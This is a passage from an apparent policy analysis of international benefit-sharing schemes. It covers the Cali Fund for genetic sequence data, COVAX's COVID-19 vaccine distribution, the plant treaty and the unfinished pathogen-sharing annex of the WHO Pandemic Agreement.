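Governments agreed on the terms in Cali, Colombia, on 1 November 2024, in the CBD decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The Cali Fund opened the following February. It is meant to collect money from companies in sectors that depend on genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

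The suggested payment is 1 percent of a company's annual profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue. Small companies are exempt. According to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on*, a company should contribute if it meets two of three conditions, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in profit. Public institutions do not pay, although Inf'OGM points out that they license patents based on the same data to industry.

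The fund's designers said it could raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms TierraViva AI and Prozomix had given $1,000 and $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had given $1,085. Two others had pledged $3,571 in total.

The smallest company the fund is aimed at, with $50 million in turnover, would owe $50,000, about seven times the total the fund has received. If the three contributors paid at the suggested rates, they all fall far below the thresholds, so the only companies that have paid are probably ones nobody expected to pay. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reported that when the first $1,000 arrived, a spokesperson for the Convention said it showed the fund was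 "fully operational".

The total is low because the payments are voluntary. In terms of the earlier rule, a company that ignores the fund faces no legal penalty (*L*) and loses no future cooperation (*F*), because the databases stay open to it. That leaves reputation (*R*), which hardly suffers when competitors also skip the payment. Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI told AFP that, without strong and consistent incentives across countries, firms have grounds to doubt whether they should pay while their rivals don't. The 2024 decision invites governments to pass laws or create incentives to encourage payment, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had done so or was discussing it.

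Companies give other reasons for not paying. They want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under a national law. Guilherme Cintra of the drug makers' association IFPMA said that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. The worry about paying twice is reasonable, because the fund's rules leave national benefit-sharing laws in place. It would be a more convincing explanation if the large companies had offered a smaller sum, or offered to pay for the products in which they accept that sequences played a part, but so far they have offered the fund nothing.

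The companies had never promised to pay, however, so they did not break a promise. Governments announced a fund and suggested rates for companies to contribute, but did not require them to pay.

### What the 2026 conference decided

The Convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Shortly before the end, the conference's president sent ministers a letter, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, setting out the remaining disputes. The dispute with the most money at stake was whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequence data. A hypothetical company with $10 billion in revenue, $200 million of it from such products, would owe $10 million under the first option and $200,000 under the second.

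The president's draft decision, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, postponed the question. It reaffirmed the rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent as "indicative", ordered a study of charges based on products and services, and invited views on what "direct and indirect use" of a sequence means. A new working group would report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. Countries approved all the major texts at the end of the meeting, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

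The draft also let the fund's steering committee start issuing annual certificates to companies that pay, as an incentive. The value of these certificates is uncertain because governments have not yet said whether they will recognise them under national law.

Most of the detail concerned how to divide money the fund had not yet received. Half would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition. Of that half, 20 percent would be split equally, 10 percent would favour poorer countries, and 70 percent would follow an index of each country's biodiversity. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, nine-tenths of it in those countries. But the committee cannot pay anything out before the 2028 conference unless the fund reaches $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had received by October.

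The Convention's secretariat reported nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding in its closing press release from Yerevan, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), which did not mention the Cali Fund. Donors decide how much of such funding to give and can stop giving it, whereas benefit-sharing was meant to give provider countries income they could claim as their due.

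### Seeds under the plant treaty

Crops have had a common system for longer. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004, covers 64 food crops and forages. A breeder who takes seed from a participating gene bank signs a standard contract instead of negotiating with the country of origin. A breeder who then sells a variety containing that material and stops others from breeding with it, usually with a patent, owes 0.77 percent of sales to a shared fund. Payment is voluntary if the variety stays open to other breeders.

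In 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, the Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems made the first payment based on sales, $119,083 for ten varieties. By then, gene banks had sent out millions of samples. New varieties take a decade or more to breed, and a company can lawfully avoid the charge by leaving its varieties open to others for research and breeding or by using seed from elsewhere. Governments have provided most of the money in the fund, including Norway, which gives an amount equal to 0.1 percent of its seed sales each year.

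The treaty has given breeders, including those in poor countries, quick access to seed, which is itself a benefit. It has raised less money than hoped, but that one payment under a binding contract was about seventeen times what the Cali Fund has collected in total.

### Do the rules slow research?

Many biologists think that the system does more harm than good. In 2018 K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, with more than 170 co-signatories, argued in *Science* that the Convention had led countries to treat ordinary fieldwork as potential theft. Taxonomists, who describe new species and almost never earn anything from them, wait months for permits or give up. Delay can be dangerous when the sample is a pathogen. *Navigating the policy landscape* found that 93 of the UN's 193 members have enforceable rules covering pathogens, and warned that the differences between them can hold up samples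 at the border. Hampton, who sympathises with the provider countries, concludes that public health should abandon such bargains and find another way to supply poor countries with vaccines.

Provider countries answer that control over access is the only leverage they have ever had. The Protocol already requires them to simplify procedures for non-commercial research, but they have reason to be wary because commercial projects often start as academic ones. The CSIR's work on hoodia, for example, began in the 1960s as a study of edible wild plants. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, told the Yerevan conference that the new system must not become another route for "extracting, digitising and commercialising" the South's genetic resources without consent or fair payment. Forest & Finance published the speech as *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026).

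The critics are right that the permit rules weigh most on people who handle physical specimens. Many of these people are museum curators and students with no income to share, while a company that works from a public database can avoid the permit process. This is a good reason to exempt basic research. It does not support the critics' case for weaker rules on companies, because provider countries complain mainly that those rules already miss most commercial use.

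## COVAX and the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines

In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus, and within days companies abroad were designing vaccines from the sequence. WHO's influenza contracts did not apply, so none of these companies owed WHO a share of what it made. In April, WHO and its partners launched COVAX, which was meant to buy vaccine for poor countries rather than wait for rich ones to donate their surplus, as WHO had in 2009. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By then it had delivered slightly less than half that number, and more than half of the delivered doses were donations.

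### One buyer for rich and poor

Three organisations started COVAX: WHO; CEPI, which funds vaccine research; and Gavi, an alliance of governments, companies and charities that finances vaccination in poor countries. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, formally joined them in 2021. Gavi negotiated the vaccine purchases. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) count 193 participating countries in their independent evaluation for Gavi, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*.

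Gavi used COVAX members' combined demand to negotiate advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before its maker has finished developing it, often with part of the price paid up front. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, and a country that ordered from only one manufacturer might end up with nothing. Gavi therefore planned to spread its orders over many vaccines so that members would get a share of whichever ones succeeded.

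Richer members paid for their own doses. For 92 poorer economies, including India, donors paid through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment.

Under COVAX's allocation formula, each country would in principle receive doses in proportion to its population until every country could protect 20 percent of its people, starting with health workers and the elderly. Only then could any country receive more. WHO and Gavi staff ran an algorithm to divide each batch, and a panel of independent experts reviewed the result.

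But the formula ignored doses a country had obtained elsewhere, so COVAX allocated Britain 270,000 doses for April to June 2021, although 60 percent of people there had received a first dose by June. In many poor countries the share stayed below 10 percent all year. COVAX did not begin to favour countries with low coverage until September. The earlier rule did less damage than the British example suggests, because most of the world's people live in poorer countries and dividing doses by population sends most of them there.

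### Why rich countries joined and bought elsewhere

For a rich government, COVAX was insurance. If the vaccines it had ordered directly all failed in trials, it could still draw on COVAX's wider range of vaccines. But a government that relied on COVAX alone would have had to wait its turn, so each rich country did best to join COVAX and also buy directly. The United States, the EU, China and Russia indicated early on that they would not buy through COVAX.

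COVAX's designers expected governments to buy some doses directly from developers, but far fewer than they did. By August 2020 the American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses, while COVAX had one contract, for 100 million. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024) found that by December 2020 the G20 countries had bought enough vaccine for 90 percent of their people. A year later they had enough for twice their population.

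A manufacturer with a new vaccine can't fill every order at once, so COVAX had to queue behind buyers who had signed contracts earlier. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates. Several people told Cooper and colleagues that manufacturers had supplied COVAX even later than its place in the queue warranted. No manufacturer has admitted this, and the order books are secret.

Manufacturers had a financial motive to delay deliveries to COVAX. The evaluators estimate that COVAX paid $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. While doses were scarce, sending one to COVAX instead of a rich customer cost Pfizer about $14 in revenue. The low price made COVAX affordable for donors, but it may also have encouraged manufacturers to postpone its orders.

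Rich members' payments to COVAX arrived before most donor money and covered most of its running costs. Cooper and colleagues still conclude that including these members made COVAX more complex and diluted its purpose, and that these drawbacks outweighed the benefits. They recommend that a future scheme concentrate on the countries least able to buy for themselves.

### India stops exporting

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, seemed to offer a way around the queue. In June 2020 AstraZeneca licensed Serum to make the vaccine AstraZeneca was developing with Oxford University. Over the following months Gavi ordered 200 million doses from Serum at $3 each. Gavi paid half of the $600 million in advance, with money the Gates Foundation put at risk, so that Serum could expand its factories to supply poorer countries.

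COVAX came to depend on this one company, which was due to supply 64 percent of the doses in COVAX's first three allocation rounds, covering January to May 2021. AstraZeneca itself was to supply 30 percent and Pfizer 6 percent.

The plan worked for a few weeks. On 24 February Ghana received COVAX's first international delivery, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. Forty-two days later COVAX had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries. By then a deadly second wave had reached India, and its government had halted vaccine exports.

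Serum kept producing vaccine for India, and by October it had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to the national vaccination programme. India bought these doses itself and did not take the ones COVAX had paid for, but it benefited from factory capacity that Gavi's advance payment had helped build for export.

India's decision is a clear case of shortage at home overriding supply abroad. It was also one of the more defensible cases, because India was one of the 92 economies COVAX was meant to help, and doses kept there still protected people in a fairly poor country. The decision hurt countries with no manufacturer of their own, especially in Africa. Gavi's contracts, like WHO's influenza contracts, bound the manufacturer but not the government that could stop its exports.

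UNICEF had warned of this risk in confidential memos, after similar trouble buying protective equipment from India. People involved in the deal told the evaluators that COVAX still had not approached the Indian government about export controls before the halt. Cooper and colleagues think relying on Serum was reasonable at the time, because COVAX may have had no other supplier able and willing to provide so much vaccine in early 2021.

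COVAX looked for replacements and signed contracts with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May, and with three Chinese companies in June and July. Some of these vaccines still lacked WHO approval, and Moderna agreed to supply only small volumes that year.

### The forecasts fall

In January 2021 COVAX forecast 640 million doses by June. By 8 September, according to Gavi (2021), it had delivered 240 million to 139 countries, although it held legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion. In the same statement, COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion and moved its target of 2 billion to early 2022. The delivery totals in the table come from Pushkaran and colleagues.

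| Target or forecast | Doses expected | Due by | Doses delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target, 2020 | 2 billion | End of 2021 | 957 million |
| January 2021 | 640 million | June 2021 | 83 million |
| September 2021 | 1.425 billion | End of 2021 | 957 million |

COVAX delivered about three-quarters of the year's doses after the September statement. Even the reduced forecast, made less than four months before the end of the year, was about 50 percent too high.

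The shortfall was much smaller for the poorer countries than for COVAX as a whole. COVAX had meant to send 950 million doses to the 92 donor-supported economies and sent 833 million, or 88 percent. Self-financing countries were due another 950 million and got about 110 million, though many had bought vaccine elsewhere by then. People in humanitarian emergencies whom government programmes could not reach fared worst. They got 3.2 million doses from a reserve that was meant to supply 50 million.

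By volume, COVAX came fairly close to its target for the poorer countries. But most of the doses arrived in the last months of the year, too late to protect people during earlier waves of infection.

### Most donations came late

COVAX's designers had left donations out of the plan because of WHO's experience in 2009. By December 2020, however, it was clear that many rich countries would have more vaccine than they needed, and COVAX published principles for sharing the surplus. Under these principles, donors were to give early in 2021, in large and predictable quantities, and let COVAX choose the recipients. France sent the first donation, of 105,600 doses, in April 2021.

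de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022), in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*, checked what happened next. They took deliveries from UNICEF's public COVID-19 vaccine dashboard and compared them with the pledges COVAX had published. They found that COVAX delivered 910 million doses in 2021, and that 543 million of these, or 60 percent, were donations.

The evaluators and Pushkaran's team give the year's total as 957 million. None of the sources explains the difference, but the most likely reason is timing. A dose that left a factory in late December might count as shipped in 2021 but delivered in 2022, and UNICEF may have added late reports after de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng took their figures. More than half of the donated doses arrived in the last six weeks of 2021, at least 6 million a day. The gap of 47 million is therefore about a week of donations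 at that rate, and it does not change any conclusion about COVAX.

By the end of the year the United States had delivered 43 percent of the doses it had pledged, France 37 percent, Canada 31 percent and Britain 22 percent. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered all of theirs. Some governments claimed to have met their pledges by counting doses that had been accepted by COVAX but not yet shipped to any recipient.

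Not all of these low percentages reflect broken promises, because donors had until mid-2022 to deliver some of the doses. The United States gave 41 percent of the doses donated worldwide, more than any other country, and had announced large deliveries for early 2022. The percentages are better evidence that donors scheduled their donations to follow their own vaccination campaigns. Britain told its citizens that the doses it gave away were "not needed for the domestic rollout".

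Most of the doses the United States donated were ordered for COVAX rather than taken from surplus. In June 2021 the United States arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses, and in September it doubled the number. It paid for some of them and COVAX paid for the rest. This supply was far more predictable than other countries' surplus doses, and it filled much of the gap that India's export halt had left.

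Surplus doses caused problems even when they arrived. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left. In that time a country had to move the vaccine from the airport to its clinics and find people who wanted it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccine often took a series of flights to reach the provinces and was then almost impossible to redirect. Some countries refused doses close to expiry. Donors also often gave little notice, and some chose the recipients themselves.

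Manufacturers caused part of the delay. Leaked American contracts barred the government from using the doses outside the United States. Donors also had to agree with the manufacturer and Gavi on who would pay if a vaccine injured someone. The EU took six months or longer to agree terms with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, and Moderna did not accept terms for 70 million doses until mid-November. Governments had signed contracts that made sharing difficult, in some cases knowingly, because they wanted favourable terms for their own supply.

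### Too much vaccine in 2022

Two outside evaluations together cover COVAX from start to finish. One, by Cooper's team at the consultancy Itad, covers 2020 and 2021. The team analysed delivery data, reviewed documents, surveyed and interviewed officials, and examined six countries in detail, including Senegal, Vietnam and India. Few representatives of the 92 economies responded, so the evaluation has less evidence of their views on COVAX than of the views of donors and staff.

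RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) continues the account to the end of 2023. It draws on more than 60 interviews, a survey of 133 people in 62 countries, and case studies of six other countries. The four agencies that ran COVAX commissioned it. Itad also worked on this evaluation, with Cooper as deputy team leader, so the two reports confirm each other less strongly than reports by separate teams would.

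The vaccine shortage ended quickly. By the start of 2022 COVAX had secured access to as many as 4 billion doses of ten vaccines, but demand was falling. People had become less afraid of the virus, and in some countries false rumours about the vaccines had spread while deliveries were still small. Senegal's health officials said COVAX's vaccine arrived after many people had lost interest.

COVAX now wanted to get out of purchase commitments it had made. It had firm orders for 2.2 billion doses, and RTI International reports that it negotiated them down to 1.4 billion. It could decline further doses because more than half of the supply it had secured was options to buy. COVAX also continued to accept donations, partly to keep donors content, which left even less room for the vaccine it had ordered. About 9 percent of its doses were wasted before reaching any country.

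Risking an oversupply was sensible in 2021, when nobody knew how many vaccines would succeed or whether new variants would require more doses. But some of the people RTI International interviewed wondered whether manufacturers would trust a similar buyer next time. A manufacturer that expects the buyer to renegotiate once the emergency fades has another reason to put richer customers first.

COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, having shipped 1.98 billion doses, almost exactly its original target but two years late. Of those doses, 53 percent were bought and 47 percent were donated.

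### Why so little came in early 2021

The first reason Gavi gave, in its September 2021 statement, was that rich countries had bought much of the early supply while COVAX was still raising funds. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion, but Gavi had received only $400 million. Its rules required it to have the money before it signed a binding order, and it refused to cover the gap from its core budget.

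Late funding probably mattered less than Gavi suggests. Some senior insiders told Cooper's team that a lack of cash had never delayed a finished contract, though others disagreed. COVAX also had substantial funds for months before it signed with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Earlier funding might have secured it an earlier place in some queues, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could ever have outbid rich governments.

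India's export halt explains why deliveries collapsed in the spring, but not the whole shortfall. If Serum's 64 percent share of the first allocations also applied to the January forecast, the other manufacturers should have supplied about 230 million doses by June. COVAX delivered 83 million from all its suppliers, including Serum's shipments before the halt.

Losing Serum did so much damage because COVAX could not replace it, largely because rich countries had ordered early and other factories had already sold most of their output for the first half of the year. Pushkaran and colleagues call these direct deals the biggest factor in COVAX's failure, and this explanation fits the evidence better than the others proposed. But some of the early orders also increased the world's supply, because American and European money paid for research and factories before anyone knew that the vaccines would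 work. The harm came from those countries keeping more doses than they could use while health workers elsewhere had none.

de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng put more of the blame on COVAX itself. They describe a partnership with blurred responsibilities, in which donor governments and drug companies sat on the boards of the agencies involved. Its principles for donors were voluntary. COVAX publicly thanked donors who had ignored them, and it imposed no penalty on companies that delivered late. In November 2021 Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO adviser, demanded that manufacturers "show us the queue", but COVAX had signed contracts that did not give it that right.

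Gavi's staff replied that confidentiality agreements limited what they could say, and that criticism would not have moved governments under such pressure from their own voters. They were probably right about governments in early 2021, when the cost of sharing (*C* in the earlier rule) was very high and criticism from Gavi would have added little to the loss of reputation (*R*). By the autumn, rich countries had surplus doses and *C* was much lower, so publishing which countries were late might have brought some donations forward. Cooper and colleagues call Gavi's silence a missed opportunity. Better governance might therefore have shortened the delay, but it would not have increased the supply of vaccine in the spring.

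Low-income countries' limited capacity to administer vaccines mattered mostly at the end of 2021. By December, COVAX had sent these countries enough vaccine to give 22 percent of their people a first dose, but only 9 percent had received one from any source. Clinics lacked refrigerators, syringes and staff. Gavi had expected the World Bank and others to pay for the rollout, and did not approve its own main funding package, of $775 million, until June. Countries had spent little of it by the end of the year.

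Part of that gap was unavoidable, because doses that arrived in late December could not have been given by the 31st. Donors widened it by sending so many doses at once, close to expiry. Weak health systems can't explain the lack of doses in the months before. Togo, a low-income country, received its first doses in March 2021 and had fully vaccinated 93 percent of its health workers by the end of May.

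### Most of the vaccine in the poorest countries

COVAX's defenders point out that without it the poorest countries would have had very little vaccine. In 2021 it supplied 79 percent of the vaccine that reached the low-income countries among the 92 economies it supported. In lower-middle-income countries other than India it supplied 38 percent, because these countries could buy more themselves. By June 2021, its worst period, COVAX had already delivered more vaccine than its predecessor, the WHO effort, did in the whole of the 2009 pandemic.

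Coverage kept rising after the first year. In the 92 economies, the share of people who had completed a first course of vaccination rose from 28 percent in January 2022 to 52 percent in November. Across 34 countries that had started below 10 percent and received extra help, it rose from 3 percent to 28 percent by May 2023. Some of this protection came too late to save many lives, because much of the population had already had the disease.

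Nobody has measured how many deaths COVAX itself prevented. Watson and colleagues (2022), whom Cooper's team cites, used a model to estimate that vaccination averted 7.4 million deaths in the 92 economies in 2021. That figure covers vaccines from every source and includes India, which made most of its own doses. RTI International had planned a modelling study of COVAX's impact but dropped it.

COVAX's 79 percent share also overstates how much vaccine it added, because some doses would have arrived without it. Donors sent 30 percent of their donated doses directly to other countries, and would presumably have sent more that way without COVAX. The African Union's own purchasing scheme paid about the same price for Pfizer's vaccine as COVAX did. But a poor country acting alone had little chance of a contract while supplies were short. Pushkaran and colleagues found that 31 of the 52 African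 Union members with data had made no direct deal with a manufacturer by the end of 2021, and classed them as entirely dependent on COVAX. Nine of the 31 had received enough vaccine from COVAX for a fifth of their people.

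## The Pandemic Agreement and the unfinished rules on sharing vaccines

COVAX had to compete for vaccine with governments that had more money and had ordered earlier. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to give WHO a claim on part of manufacturers' output before the next pandemic starts. WHO already has such a claim for influenza through its contracts. But governments can't sign the agreement yet because they haven't settled the rules that would put the claim into effect.

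### Twenty percent, or somewhat less

The promise is in Article 12 of the text that WHO (2025) adopted. Each "participating manufacturer" must sign a legally binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, it must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen responsible. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO to buy at "affordable prices", "with flexibility" that depends on the company's nature and capacity.

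So only the donated 10 percent is a firm minimum. News reports often overstate the promise by describing the second 10 percent as a fixed share sold at cost. A company that donated 10 percent and reserved another 3 percent might well comply. The minimum is still more than the 8 percent that many influenza vaccine makers have agreed to donate.

The phrase "real-time" may matter more than the percentage. By early April 2021, people around the world had received about 700 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, while COVAX had delivered 38 million. A 10 percent share would have been 70 million doses, and a 20 percent share 140 million, at a time when many poor countries had not finished vaccinating their nurses.

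The 20 percent applies only in a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert under the International Health Regulations. For a public health emergency of international concern, the level below it, Article 12 requires the annex to include "options" for access to vaccines and sets no percentage. Licences for manufacturers in developing countries are also only an option.

### Lighter duties for governments

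Neither WHO's influenza contracts nor Gavi's orders could stop a government from banning exports, and the Pandemic Agreement offers only slightly more protection against such bans. In Article 14, governments "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A government that halted exports during a deadly wave of infection, as India did in 2021, could argue that its ban met all four conditions.

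Much of Article 14 covers problems that COVAX complained about. Under the article, governments should avoid stockpiling more than they need and should publish the terms of their purchase contracts. When they donate, they should let others choose the recipients, send doses with enough shelf life, and give in large and predictable quantities. But nearly all of these provisions contain qualifiers such as "shall endeavour" and "as appropriate". Governments promise only to "consider" reserving part of their own purchases for countries in need.

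The penalties for governments are equally light. The body that reviews how countries carry out the agreement must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes between governments go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing. The exit rule is stricter, because a government must wait two years after joining before it can give notice, and the notice takes effect a year later. A government that wanted to leave at the start of a pandemic would therefore remain bound through the first year. This protects the agreement's few firm duties, but those include only a minority of the duties that matter in a shortage.

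### A treaty nobody can sign

Article 12 leaves the working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex must define which pathogens are covered, what the contracts contain and who counts as a participating manufacturer. Governments left these questions open in 2025 to get the agreement adopted, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026).

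The agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects countries that would supply pathogens, because otherwise they would take on duties to detect and report outbreaks while the vaccine share was still under negotiation. Article 12 also requires all parts of the PABS system to start at the same time, so nobody can begin collecting samples under it before benefit sharing starts. But a dispute over the annex also delays the rest of the treaty.

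Governments were supposed to finish the rules by May 2026. The talks in March and April ended without a deal, and on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time. On 22 May the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year and instructed the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts". Buder (2026) thinks this instruction leaves less room for a system of voluntary benefits (*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

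In July, negotiators compared two rival designs, one from African countries and one from the EU, and adopted neither. In September they worked on definitions and on what a country must do after it finds a dangerous pathogen. When the November session opened, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the final stage of the talks on the main agreement, was put forward as co-chair (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That session also ended without an annex, and governments restated their aim of having one ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO.

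Adoption would not bind anyone immediately. Sixty governments or regional bodies must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and WHO would still have to sign the contracts. If a new coronavirus spread before then, WHO would have no contractual claim on the vaccine. The 2025 resolution only urges governments to act "on a voluntary basis" in the meantime, so WHO would be in roughly the same position as when swine flu began.

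### What the two sides want

More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Most of these countries belong to WHO's Africa Group or the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 developing and emerging economies. They want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and grant non-exclusive licences, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026).

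The Group for Equity includes China, India and Brazil, which all produce vaccines, so the dispute is only loosely one between poor and rich countries. India would supply pathogens and wants a guaranteed share, but it is also home to a manufacturer whose exports it has blocked before.

Under the African design, called the "federated model", a country that finds a new virus keeps the sample and the raw genetic data in a national or regional institution. A manufacturer gets access to them only after it accepts that institution's terms and signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

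The EU's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. Its supporters fear that otherwise a university researcher who only wants to compare two viruses would have to accept the same contract as a company about to sell a vaccine. In Buder's account, the EU and other industrialised countries warn that uniform terms could slow research, burden small firms and drive scientists and companies to get their data elsewhere.

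The designs have more in common than the speeches suggest. Both include binding contracts, a laboratory network that WHO coordinates, and a permanent identifier that links each genetic sequence to the sample it came from. The main disagreement over contracts is how much to fix in advance. Developing countries want the annex to contain complete standard contracts. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum requirements and for WHO to then negotiate with each company separately.

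The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the developing countries' approach "transactional" and unlikely to produce good results. Speaking for the Group for Equity, Indonesia replied in September that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to", as Cullinan reported.

The influenza contracts, which WHO negotiated one by one, support Indonesia's position on this point. A standard contract would make it harder for a company to get a small reserve or confidential terms. It might also deter some companies from signing, which is a real drawback if signing is voluntary. The argument for exempting early research is stronger than the argument for negotiating each company's terms separately, and a standard contract could include that exemption.

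The two sides also disagree about how much companies should pay. Some governments want the payments to cover only the system's running costs, while others want them to rise with sales of the resulting products, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*.

At the September session, each side tied its own duties closely to the other's. Many countries, especially developed ones, proposed that a government notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others wanted to assess the risk first, because such a virus might turn up in a remote animal population and threaten nobody. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries resisted access contracts and early benefits (*WHO Member States proceed carefully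 with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which sympathises with that position.

### Who controls the sequence

The richer countries' best evidence for open data is how soon companies started developing COVID-19 vaccines after the genome was made public. Even a week-long registration step would have delayed them. Developing countries can cite the same events, because the vaccines developed from that freely shared genome went mostly to richer countries first.

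Sharing pathogen sequences quickly with conditions attached may be easier than either side implies. During outbreaks in 2026, Swiss researchers published a hantavirus sequence on the Pathoplexus database with no restrictions. Ugandan and Congolese researchers published an Ebola sequence there that everyone could see, but they restricted how others could use it. That condition is much lighter than a contract for vaccine, so the example does not show whether companies would accept such a contract as quickly.

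A more basic objection is that controlling access to pathogens and their sequences gives little leverage. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that companies can usually get a pathogen from another source and that tracing every use of a sequence may be impractical. He would enforce sharing when governments authorise and buy the finished product, because manufacturers cannot avoid that stage.

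Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. That is true, but finding the sequence may be enough for a company in a hurry. Love's proposal fits better with what happened under the Cali Fund, where companies that could use public data for free paid almost nothing.

His proposal also has a weakness, because the governments whose approval matters most to a manufacturer are those with the largest markets, and in a pandemic they want the vaccine approved immediately. Manufacturers would not believe a regulator that threatened to keep a working vaccine from its own citizens until the company had signed with WHO. The condition would have to apply earlier, for example in government contracts that fund research. Article 9 of the agreement already asks governments to develop policies on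 such contract terms.

### Twenty percent of whose output?

The United States stopped taking part in the talks in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. It formally left a year later and therefore has no duties under the agreement. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO if the annex allows it, but their government would not have promised to let the doses leave the country.

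If the companies that sign make a fraction *p* of the world's vaccine, WHO can claim up to 0.2*p* of world output, with a guaranteed donation of 0.1*p*. If they make half of it, the 20 percent target amounts to 10 percent of world output and the guaranteed donation to 5 percent.

Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had joined the system, WHO would have received 2.2 billion doses under the target, and the donated half alone would have exceeded everything COVAX delivered by that December. Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson made roughly 4 billion of the doses. Without those three companies, the target would have been about 1.4 billion doses and the donation about 700 million. This somewhat overstates the loss, because Pfizer made many of its doses in Europe with BioNTech, a German company that might have signed.

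The companies that stay out may also be the ones whose vaccine is most wanted. A manufacturer that could sell a billion doses at $20 each gives up $2 billion in revenue by donating a tenth of them, while a rival that has not signed keeps all of its revenue. Signing gives a company reliable access to pathogens, but that access is worth less if the data are public or if its government can obtain samples through bilateral health deals, as the United States has arranged with nearly three dozen countries. The dispute over open data is therefore partly about how large *p* will be.

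### Mpox after COVAX

The mpox emergency gives some idea of how governments behave without the agreement. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was spreading fast in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours in 2024. WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August that year and ended it on 5 September 2025. Several rich countries had already stockpiled vaccines. The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, said the continent needed 10 million doses.

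The first doses arrived quickly. The United States sent 10,000 to Nigeria within two weeks of the declaration, and the EU got almost 100,000 to Congo in about three weeks. In 2009, the first donated swine flu vaccine took seven months to arrive.

The larger quantities arrived much more slowly. In November 2024 WHO expected more than 5.8 million doses to be available to its allocation scheme by the end of the year, including about 3 million from Japan. In April 2025 it reported that just over a million doses, roughly a fifth of the number expected, had reached ten countries. People had received about 650,000 of those doses, nine in ten of them in Congo.

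The shortfall had causes besides the donors. UN buyers normally require WHO's formal approval, which the main vaccine did not get until a month into the emergency. Japan's vaccine needs a two-pronged needle that health workers had to learn to use. The expected 5.8 million was a forecast of supply, so missing it is weaker evidence of bad faith than missing a signed delivery date.

The American pledge is harder to excuse. President Joe Biden promised a million doses in September 2024. By July 2025 about 91,000 had arrived, and an Africa CDC official told Politico that nearly 800,000 of the others were too close to expiry to ship. The United States had no mpox vaccine shortage at home to explain this. But the administration had changed, and the new one had cut foreign aid and begun leaving WHO. This is an example of Patell and Guest's type shift.

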